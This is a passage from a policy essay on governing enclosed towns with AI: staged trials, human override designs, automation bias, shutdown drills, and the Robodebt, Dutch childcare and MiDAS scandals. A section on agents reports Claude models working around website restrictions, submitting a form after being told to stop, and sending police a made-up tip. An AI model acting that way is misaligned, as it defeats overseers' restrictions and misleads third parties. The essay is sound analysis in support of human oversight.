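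Most of the developers accept these limits but rightly argue that a first mistake is still safer in a simulation than in a town. A simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If simulated residents exploit a tax rule in a world with only wood, stone and houses, real people, who can hire accountants, will probably exploit it too. But if the simulated residents don't exploit it, the simulation may have left out the tools they would have used.

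Emergence World also draws a practical lesson about laws and physical limits. A written instruction not to steal works only if the agent obeys it, whereas a software check that blocks the payment works whatever the agent decides, as long as the check has no gaps. A founder who says that the system "knows" not to cut off the clinic should have to show that the system is unable to do so.

### A staged trial

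Akkil and colleagues recommend testing systems where they will be used, alongside the other systems they will interact with, instead of certifying each model alone, but the researchers don't set out a procedure. For heating in the enclosed town of 4,000 homes, an assessor could require five stages, each with a rule for ending it. The numbers are illustrative, and a town might choose stricter ones.

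| Stage | What happens | Who decides about the heat | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | The system handles records of past winters, with planted errors such as an occupied flat listed as empty | Nobody lives under it | It does no better than simple rotation, or misses the planted errors |
| 2. Shadow running | It receives live data for a full year, and its decisions go only into a log | Engineers | It would have cut off a home with a medical need, or nobody can explain its choices |
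| 3. Advice | Engineers see its proposals, and testers slip in some bad ones | Engineers | Engineers approve more than 1 in 20 of the bad ones |
| 4. Volunteers | Its decisions bind 200 homes, with staff on call | The system, where staff can quickly reverse a decision | It seriously harms anyone, or the worst-off tenth do worse than similar homes outside the trial |
| 5. One service | It controls heating for the whole town until a fixed date | The system, within the same limits | Either of the rules in stage 4 applies, or anyone changes the model or its objective function without repeating stage 2 |

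Shadow running has to include a winter, because good performance in July is weak evidence that a heating system works. Shadow running also gives the assessor a list of cases in which the system and the engineers disagreed. Someone should visit a sample of those homes, since both might be relying on the same faulty records. The third stage tests the engineers as much as the machine. If automation bias leads them to approve obviously bad proposals, their presence in later stages offers little protection.

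The people who run the trial should write down the stopping rules before it starts, and someone the founder can't dismiss should apply them. Drug trials often work this way, with an independent committee that sees the results early and can recommend stopping. A founder who sets the rules afterwards can nearly always find a measure on which the system did well. Each rule also needs a working fallback, because nobody will dare to stop the trial on a cold night if the engineers have forgotten how to run rotation by hand.

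Some rules should take effect without a meeting. The paper on Emergence World suggests that early warnings may be possible, because the towns had diverged within the first week. But the company's web account suggests that societies of agents can collapse too suddenly for people to step in. For a heating system, it would be safer to plan for sudden collapse and have a simple device return control to the engineers when, for example, any occupied home falls below a set temperature.

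A trial with no errors is weaker evidence than founders tend to suggest. Suppose the system makes five decisions about each of the 200 volunteer homes, 1,000 in all, and gets none wrong. A system with a true error rate of 3 in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving that result. At that rate, five decisions for each of the town's 4,000 homes would produce about 60 wrongful cutoffs. Volunteers are also likely to be healthier, keener on technology and better able to complain than their neighbours, so the trial should recruit some households that find such systems difficult.

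The founder's best objection is that the trials take too long. Stages 2 and 4 would each need a winter, and by then the developer may have replaced the model twice. The town could keep the version it tested, if the developer agrees to support it, but it would miss some improvements. Or it could put each new version through the replay and a shorter shadow run, which would be quicker but might not reveal faults that appear only in a real winter. For heating, the older version is probably the better choice, because it has already worked through a winter with real homes.

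## Keeping people able to overrule the system

Even a system that has passed every stage of a trial will sometimes make mistakes about a household, so somebody must be able to notice and reverse them. A founder can have a person approve every decision, keep only a switch that turns the whole system off, or choose something in between. These designs differ in how many staff they need, how quickly they work and which errors they catch.

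### How many people it takes

Suppose the system makes 50,000 decisions a day about permits, payments, water and door access. Having people review them all, at five minutes each, would take about 4,170 hours a day, or some 520 people on eight-hour shifts. Because the city runs all year and an employee works perhaps 220 days, it would have to hire about 860 reviewers. Mableton, a city of nearly 80,000 people in the US state of Georgia, has 60 employees, according to its mayor (Owens, 2026, *Mableton is leading AI integration with trust at the center*).

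Reviewing a random 1 per cent of decisions takes only about five people. A sample is good at finding faults that affect many residents. If a software update makes the system mishandle 300 cases in a day, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the system wrongly lists a single flat as empty, the chance of sampling that case is 1 per cent, and a reviewer who reads it the next morning is too late to prevent a night without heating.

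Full review can also add errors. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 decisions are wrong, or 150 a day, and the city's 860 paid reviewers correct half of them. If they also mistakenly overturn 1 per cent of the 49,850 correct decisions, they create nearly 500 new errors, and the daily total rises from 150 to about 570. Review would reduce the total only if reviewers overturned fewer than about 1 in 660 correct decisions.

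Cutting off a flat's heating by mistake can kill someone, which is much worse than wasting fuel by heating it unnecessarily. Reviewers who can only restore a service do little damage even when they are wrong, so a city short of staff should start with them.

### Six designs

The table assumes 50,000 decisions a day. The other quantities are illustrative.

| Design | Workload | Speed | Error it catches best |
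|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each decision | About 520 people a day | Minutes, or longer with a queue | A visible mistake in one case |
| Review of exceptions | About 12 people, for 400 cases at 15 minutes each | Minutes to hours | A mistake in the kinds of case the city has named |
| Veto within a time limit | One person for every 96 decisions read | As long as the delay | A mistake that somebody spots before the deadline |
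| Standing assembly | A few dozen rules a year | Weeks | A rule or goal that residents reject |
| Expiry dates on powers | About one renewal a week, for 50 powers renewed yearly | Months | A power that nobody has checked since granting it |
| Full shutdown with manual services | A standby crew and regular drills | Seconds to stop, hours to replace | A fault that affects everything |

Requiring human approval before each decision is too slow for power cuts on a cold night. Rotating cuts leave 1,333 homes without power at a time, and spending five minutes checking each home would take 111 hours. The duty engineer could approve the whole rotation plan in five minutes, but without checking any particular home. Approval suits decisions that cover many people and can wait, such as next year's rents.

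If the system chooses which exceptions people review by flagging the cases it is unsure about, reviewers will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Nothing looked unusual about the old man's flat, because the record listed it as empty. It is safer to choose cases by their consequences and have a person review every decision to cut off heat, water, income or access to a home. If there are 400 of these a day, twelve or thirteen people could review them all at fifteen minutes each, which is long enough to phone the household.

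Under a time-limited veto, a decision waits for a set period, such as a day, and then takes effect unless somebody stops it. Five reviewers can read 480 of the 50,000 decisions in that day, and the rest take effect unread. The delay is more useful if the system also notifies the resident, who knows whether the flat is occupied and can check the decision at no cost to the city. For the most harmful decisions, the founder can reverse the default, so that a cutoff lapses unless a person confirms it.

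None of this catches a bad rule that the system applies correctly. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) distinguish the harm AI does when it malfunctions from the harm it does when it works "too well", and argue that the two need different remedies. Cutting off the heaviest users was the second kind of harm, because a reviewer who compared all 667 cutoffs with the rule would have found no mistakes.

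A standing assembly of residents could ask why the formula ignores family size. It would need the power to change the formula and its own staff to examine the data. It would also need enough members, and Sensay Island's override assembly has few. Mushkani proposes supervising municipal AI by the legal standard of what a reasonable person would do. This standard is vaguer than a score, but residents can argue about it without an engineer's help.

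Expiry dates keep people from neglecting the powers the city has handed over. Each power ends on a fixed day unless people renew it, so somebody has to review it. But renewal can become a habit. The United States Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed most of them or made them permanent, and the last three lapsed only in 2020.

A town could combine designs. People could check every cutoff and a 1 per cent sample of everything else, while an assembly decides the rules, with expiry dates that force it to act. The daily review would take about 18 people instead of 520.

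### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Those 18 people help only if they disagree with the system when it is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 79.7 and 19.8 per cent of the time. Some of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, but a town hall is unlikely to have reviewers this well trained.

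Newer experiments give lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, reports that people switched to wrong advice 9.0 per cent of the time in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other.

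The 7 per cent in the tumour study understates the problem, because it is calculated over all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Both newer experiments measured only what happens when people follow bad advice, not how often they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A town would lose track of a man in a supposedly empty flat through this second kind of error.

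The newer figures may also be lower because participants gave their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding before seeing the machine's advice reduced over-reliance. A city could do the same by hiding the system's proposal until the reviewer has made a choice. The reviewer would then have to decide each case unaided, which is practical for 400 cutoffs a day but not for 50,000 decisions.

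The design of the screen also affects whether people overrule the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a form, people will approve more often, and the founder may take those approvals as proof of the system's quality.

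Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare. If 3 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, someone who reads 96 a shift will see a wrong one only every three or four days. Weapons are also rare in airport luggage, so scanners sometimes insert a fake image of a gun to test the operator. A city's founder needs a similar test to know whether the review works. The city can keep planting false cases long after the trial has ended and publish the share that reviewers catch.

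A second AI could check all 50,000 decisions at far lower cost than people could, but it might also defer to the first AI's mistakes. The 2026 pilot study that summarises the mammogram experiment also gave false findings to AI agents reading medical images, and how much the agents deferred to those findings depended on their stated source. The second AI therefore needs to be tested with planted errors as much as the people do.

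### When oversight gives false comfort

The legal scholar Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the public can be less protected with a human reviewer than without one. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. In Green's view, most research shows that people can't reliably do what these policies require. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode software recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

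Green's second objection is political. Because the policies are supposed to provide a safeguard, governments feel free to adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject, and when something goes wrong they blame the person using the tool. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives did do a poor job, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

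Goldsmith and Yang (2025) take a milder view in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. They think AI redistributes officials' discretion more than it removes it. In Valencia, Spain, software called SALER looks for irregularities in public contracts, and civil servants decide what to make of each alert. This division of work is sensible because an alert only opens an inquiry. But it doesn't fully answer Green, since officials can formally keep their discretion and still use it badly.

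Evidence on explanations is mixed. Green cites studies in which explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. However, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports a benefit in its title, though fairer decisions are not necessarily more accurate. The difference may depend on how easy the answer is to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For example, someone can check "Flat 12 is empty because its meter has read zero for a month" by knocking on the door, but a list of forty weighted factors is hard to check.

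Green also accepts that people sometimes oversee algorithms well, as when child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. The critique is about people who judge one decision at a time, so it applies only weakly to an assembly that can change the rule. Green proposes a similar kind of control, in which an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get democratic approval before using it. An AI-governed enclosed city has no elected body to give that approval, so a founder who accepts Green's argument has to create one or submit to one outside the city.

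Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when Green discussed it, goes further than most of the 41 policies. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. For most face-recognition matches, two people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 doesn't require a city to measure how often its reviewers catch a planted error, which is the evidence Green asks for.

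### From running services to supervising them

People also lose the ability to overrule a system when they stop doing the work themselves. For *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?*, Jieutsa (2026) interviewed eleven city managers in Quebec using scenarios in which municipal AI moves from assisting decisions to making them. Jieutsa describes a drift towards "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise algorithmic systems instead of running the services. Eleven people in one province are a small sample, and their responses to scenarios show what they expect, which may differ from what they would do.

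Jieutsa's *The status quo* examines the AI that Quebec's cities already use, drawing on 77 documents and interviews with 13 local officials, six of them elected. The cities use AI to forecast water consumption, find potholes and plan winter road treatment. Jieutsa found no declared plan to hand over power. The tools became part of the daily routine because they were efficient, and they began to shape which problems officials saw. Cities also came to depend on outside suppliers. Jieutsa recommends citizens' assemblies and more expertise inside city halls. The expertise is probably more urgent, because an assembly needs somebody who can explain how the systems work.

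The council of Humppila, a Finnish town of just over 2,000 residents, abolished the posts of administrative director and technical director to save about €150,000, according to Kommersant's *Официальных полномочий нейросети не передавали* (2026). The mayor took over the first job with help from AI agents, and several employees share the second. The AI has no formal powers and the mayor answers for its use, so people can still overrule it. But if the agents stopped, the town would have its old workload and two fewer people to do it. The mayor said that one set of regulations, which took a day with AI, might have taken months without it alongside other work.

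### Agents that don't stop at a restriction

An override depends on the system stopping when people tell it to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases of the company's Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the behaviour was persistence, with Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. In one test, a smaller model was told to stop before finally submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page.

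On 18 July, the same model also sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable". Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that American officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. A town could set a deadline for this notification in its contract with the vendor.

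Anthropic says that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and none involved Claude resisting a person trying to switch it off. They are still relevant to a city, because an override is one more restriction that can keep an agent from finishing a task. A written instruction isn't enough, as with the rule against theft in Emergence World. Engineers need to be able to cut the agent's access to the breakers and the bank account, using controls that the agent cannot change. In Philadelphia, too, the recipient's filter limited the harm.

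Finding such behaviour afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that, after earlier security incidents, the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases. That search had missed some records, and a fourth case turned up in August. The company then widened the search to 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. At five minutes per record, people would have needed about 96,000 eight-hour shifts to review the 9.2 million.

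A city that gives AI agents this much work will need AI to help monitor them, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic says that training alone may not prevent unintended actions by its models, so it also restricts access and monitors continuously. Its new blocking tools stopped all the known cases in tests, but that is weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

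### Switching off a city's allocator

Switching off the system that allocates a town's heat is harder than switching off a government chatbot, whose users can phone an office or look the answer up. The homes still need heating, and every valve, breaker and lock has to end up in some position.

On the cold night, the system is rotating the power shortage among the homes. If it stops and the breakers stay where they are, the homes that are dark at that moment stay dark until morning. If the breakers all close, every home draws power at once and the grid fails. Somebody therefore has to continue the rotation by hand. Suppose the 4,000 homes are on 40 circuits, and each circuit has to go off and come back on once an hour. At three minutes per switch, those 80 switches an hour would take four engineers working without a break, so a town that has kept only one engineer can't safely turn the system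 off.

The engineers also need information that is normally kept inside the system, such as which homes have a dialysis machine. A copy from last week, stored where the system can't alter it, would do for most purposes. It would repeat any mistakes in the original, so someone would still have to knock on the doors of flats it lists as empty.

Dividing the system into parts makes stopping it less drastic. McKinsey's *How AI-native public infrastructure changes how cities operate* reports that Singapore increasingly runs its traffic and utilities as loosely connected services, so that engineers can isolate a local failure before it spreads. The same design would let a town stop the heating allocator and leave the water running. It gives up some of the gains from coordination, but being able to fix one service at a time seems worth it. McKinsey also expects such cities to be limited by how fast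 a system responds rather than by how many staff there are. That may be true for routine adjustments, but during a shutdown the limit is the number of engineers.

A written emergency plan is weak evidence that any of this works. An assessor should watch the town do without the system, at night, in winter, and without warning the staff on duty. The first drill can cover a few volunteer streets, with the system ready to take over again if a home gets too cold. The assessor should see the staff do the following:

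- A named person restores heat to one block within ten minutes, while everything else keeps running.
- The person with authority to order a shutdown answers the phone at three in the morning, and so does the deputy when the first is away.
- Staff cut off the system's access to the equipment themselves, without asking the system or its vendor to do it.
- They run heating, water and the clinic by hand for three days, open doors with ordinary keys, and pay residents the same amount as the month before.
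- They hand services back one at a time, after correcting the system's records for what happened while it was off.

A three-day drill tests whether the town has a second crew, because the first will need sleep. The town should repeat the drill every year and record who took part, because a good result from four engineers is little evidence that the town is still prepared once three of them have left.

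## Giving residents explanations, appeals and compensation

If the system wrongly lists an old man's flat as empty and turns off his heat, an override can restore it within minutes. He still has to find out why it went off, get the record corrected and recover the cost of any harm.

1. Notice in time to act. A system has no reason to send a warning to a flat it lists as empty, so the people this error harms are the least likely to hear about it.
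2. Reasons he can check. He can answer "your meter read zero all November", but he can't answer "your allocation reflects current priorities".
3. A way to correct the data, including every copy. Otherwise the flat may be "empty" again next week.
4. A decision-maker with the power to change the result.
5. Someone liable for his hospital stay, with enough money to pay.

In the 2010s, benefit systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan failed people on most of these points. These cases are still the best record of what happens when a partly automated government is wrong about thousands of people at once, although none of the systems resembled a modern AI agent.

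### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing benefit records with tax records, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The law set a person's benefit by what they actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period. If the records differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the period and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

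Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The year's pay is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The system calculates that the person was entitled to only A$150 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and so was overpaid A$450 each time. The resulting debt is A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, but the person owes none of it. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging would have put the A$2,000 in the right fortnights and produced no debt.

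Officials had previously used averaging sparingly. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, so that recipients had to disprove the figures. The government planned about 867,000 reviews for the first three tax years alone. Some recipients needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

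In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be raised against people who hadn't responded. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with. The notices didn't explain the calculation.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging people's income might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave it misleading explanations, and it reported that the system's rules matched the legislation. Several members of the appeals tribunal, however, set debts aside because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made it easier for the department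 to correct those people's cases and keep averaging everyone else's income.

Two court challenges in 2019 finally led the government to seek advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who said that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

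Compensation for the harm itself took much longer. The Federal Court approved the first class-action settlement, of A$112 million, in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* notes that more than half of the recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50. The claimants' lawyers appealed, citing new evidence about senior officials' conduct, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed ones from mid-2028, thirteen years after the pilots, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

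The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. Nobody will be prosecuted as a result, because key admissions from the investigation aren't admissible in a criminal court.

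### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax office has paid parents a childcare allowance and recovered any overpayment afterwards. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the cabinet declined to add one. The cabinet argued in effect that the tax office should operate like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

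The Dutch tax office applied an "all or nothing" rule to childcare allowances. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and had to contribute €2,000, but paid only €1,900. Under a proportionate rule, the parent would repay 5 per cent of the allowance, or €500, but the tax office could reclaim the full €10,000. If it suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 monthly instalments, about €417 each in this example. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their car or home. Many never learned why they had lost the allowance, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

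A self-learning model selected suspicious applications for staff to check, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The data protection authority later found this use of citizenship discriminatory. People still made the decisions, so the model's role helps explain who was scrutinised more than why they were treated harshly. Funding also played a part, because the tax office received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup the sum each year by reducing incorrect payments. This gave managers a reason to keep finding such payments.

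DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 with fines, and whose two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

The National Ombudsman exposed the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, but the responsible minister at first thought it was an isolated case. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the "all or nothing" reading of the law, which it had upheld for years. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, blamed all three branches of government and found that members of parliament and journalists had driven the hard line on fraud.

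The Dutch state has been much more generous than Australia's. About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government recognised over 43,000 as victims, who had received more than €40,000 each on average by March 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Extra compensation for losses such as a job or a house has been slower because each person's circumstances must be examined more closely. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a special committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route. In September one of those routes was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

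The courts disagree about how to speed this up. The Council of State ruled in June 2026 that fining the benefits office for missed deadlines had become counterproductive. A lower court has openly departed from that ruling and still fines the office €50 a day, up to €15,000, because, it says, parents otherwise can't enforce a judgment (see Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* (2026)).

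### Michigan's MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Because it also searched claims from the previous six years, many questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped checking their accounts. If someone didn't reply, the system could find fraud, add a heavy fine and start collecting. The state took wages and tax refunds from those it accused.

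The University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of false fraud accusations at about 40,000. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent applies to findings that no human had reviewed. A later state review put the rate at 44 per cent where staff had taken some part, which is still very high.

Michigan's state auditor found in 2016 that unemployment fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, but also that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

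A car workers' union and a legal centre sued, and their case ended in 2017 with an agreement to review the findings. Another group sued for damages in 2015. The state fought that claim until its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could receive damages, then settled for US$20 million. Not everyone who was wrongly accused qualified for the settlement, according to Michigan Public (2022). It received final approval only in January 2024.

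| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule | An average counts as actual income | A small error can cancel the whole allowance | A mismatch and no reply count as fraud |
| People affected | About 381,000 refunded | Over 43,000 recognised | About 40,000 falsely accused |
| Early exposure | Victims, reporters and welfare groups | Ombudsman | Claimants' lawyers, then the state auditor |
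| What ended it | Two Federal Court cases | A ruling by the highest administrative court | The state stopped automatic findings while facing a lawsuit |
| Compensation beyond refunds | A$587 million in two settlements | At least €30,000 per recognised parent, refunds included | Part of a US$20 million settlement |

Taxpayers paid in all three cases, and the victims are taxpayers too.

### What the law requires now

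Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended considering one, with a clear path to review, plain explanations, rules open to outside experts and a body to audit the systems. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decision a computer program makes or substantially helps to make, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026). This is weak notice, because a pensioner won't learn from a privacy policy that a program has just decided her case. Agencies also have a poor record on voluntary disclosure. The information commissioner's office checked 23 of them and found four that disclosed any automated decisions, according to iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies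 to be transparent on ADM use*.

A bill from the independent MP Kate Chaney would require notice, reasons and a right to review. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the bill was still before the lower house in November and that the government had given no date for its own draft.

Australia has an example of an appeal without a real decision-maker. Since November 2025 a computer tool has set the level of home care that older people receive, and the assessors who visit them can't override it. Some people whose health had worsened were given less support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that there had been 834 requests for internal review by July, and that a bill to restore the assessors' judgement had passed only the Senate. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer or tribunal can only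 order a new assessment, after which the tool sets the level of care again.

The Netherlands added a hardship clause in 2020 and now reduces the childcare allowance proportionately. The EU's limits on automated decisions also apply there. The Dutch government also plans to pay childcare providers directly, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). This may protect parents better than any appeal, because they would not receive money they might later have to repay. In Michigan, an employee must now examine the facts before the agency can find fraud, and a discrepancy found by a computer is not enough.

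### Who would stop it in an enclosed city

In each case several institutions missed the problem or made it worse before one of them ended it. Suppose a court, an ombudsman, the press and a parliament each have a 20 per cent chance in any year of stopping a bad rule. If those chances are independent, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one of them stops it in the first year, and the average wait is about 1.7 years, compared with five years for a court alone. Real institutions depend on each other, since lawyers read newspapers and ombudsmen read court rulings, so losing three of the four might do even more damage than this calculation implies.

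An enclosed city without elected bodies has no parliament to hold an inquiry or bring down a government. It could have reporters, but the operator would control their homes and door passes. A founder could appoint an ombudsman, and many probably would, because it looks good and costs little. Robodebt shows how such an office fails when the people under investigation choose which documents it sees. Australia's government responded with a bill that requires officials to give the Ombudsman reasonable help and makes it an offence not to (iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*). In an enclosed city, the ombudsman should receive the system's logs directly, as the system writes them.

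Courts did the most to end all three failures, although the Dutch courts took years. In an AI-governed city, the founder's charter and the housing contract determine whether residents can go to court. If the contract sends every dispute to a private arbitrator chosen by the founder, a judge may never hear their case. An assessor should check that residents can sue in the host country's courts, that someone will pay for a lawyer, and that the operator has assets in that country that a court could seize.

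### An appeal that arrives in time

The Royal Commission recommended that officials not pursue a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly lets them. An enclosed city could apply the same rule to fines, suspended passes and evictions, but not to power rationing. If all 1,333 homes without power on the cold night objected and the system automatically restored their supply, demand would rise by 2 megawatts, which the town doesn't have. Rationing appeals have to go to a duty officer who can swap one home for another within minutes, and any dispute about who was right can be settled in the morning.

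The reviewer should work for someone other than the operator and should be able to replace the original decision with a new one. A successful appeal should also help people affected by the same error who never appealed. If a reviewer finds that the system treats a broken meter as an empty flat, the operator should have to search for every flat with a broken meter and publish the finding. Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted as long as it did partly because the department running it could lose case after case and treat each loss as applying to only one person.

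### Who pays when the AI made the policy

In all three scandals, people had written or chosen the faulty rule. Liability is harder to settle when the AI makes the policy, as when it dropped rotation and cut off the heaviest users. If a sick child in one of those 667 homes ended up in hospital, the family could not point to a wrong record or a software bug.

The founder chose to count heated homes and to let a machine set policy, which is a good reason to hold the founder liable. But founders can put a city into a company that owns almost nothing. The operator runs the system every day, holds the logs and is best placed to prevent harm, but it may say it only followed the founder's specification.

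Only the model's developer can repair it, but the developer did not choose its goal. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* notes that private vendors and opaque models already make responsibility unclear in ordinary government. Under a 2024 directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker is liable for injury or property damage caused by a defect, even if the maker was not negligent. The sick child's family might still lose, because a system that did what its formula rewarded may not be defective. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused income. Australia's Senate passed a bill in November that would let people sue digital services, including AI ones, directly for harm (Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026)), but the bill concerns online safety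 and probably would not cover a heating system.

An insured fund could pay residents without anyone proving fault. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in exchange people mostly gave up the right to sue. If the town had 60 wrongful cutoffs a year and paid €2,000 for each, the fund would need €120,000 a year, or €30 per home. But software can repeat the same mistake many times. One bad update that wrongly cut off all 4,000 homes would cost €8 million, or about 67 years of contributions, so the fund would need a large outside insurer. The operator would also need to contribute its own money, since otherwise residents would bear the whole cost of insuring themselves against their government's mistakes.

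The most workable arrangement is probably to make the operator liable to the resident whatever the cause of the harm, require it to carry insurance, and let it recover the compensation from the founder or developer afterwards. The resident then has one party to sue and doesn't have to work out which of the three companies caused the harm. However, operators will be more cautious and charge more.

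### Whether responsibility falls into a gap

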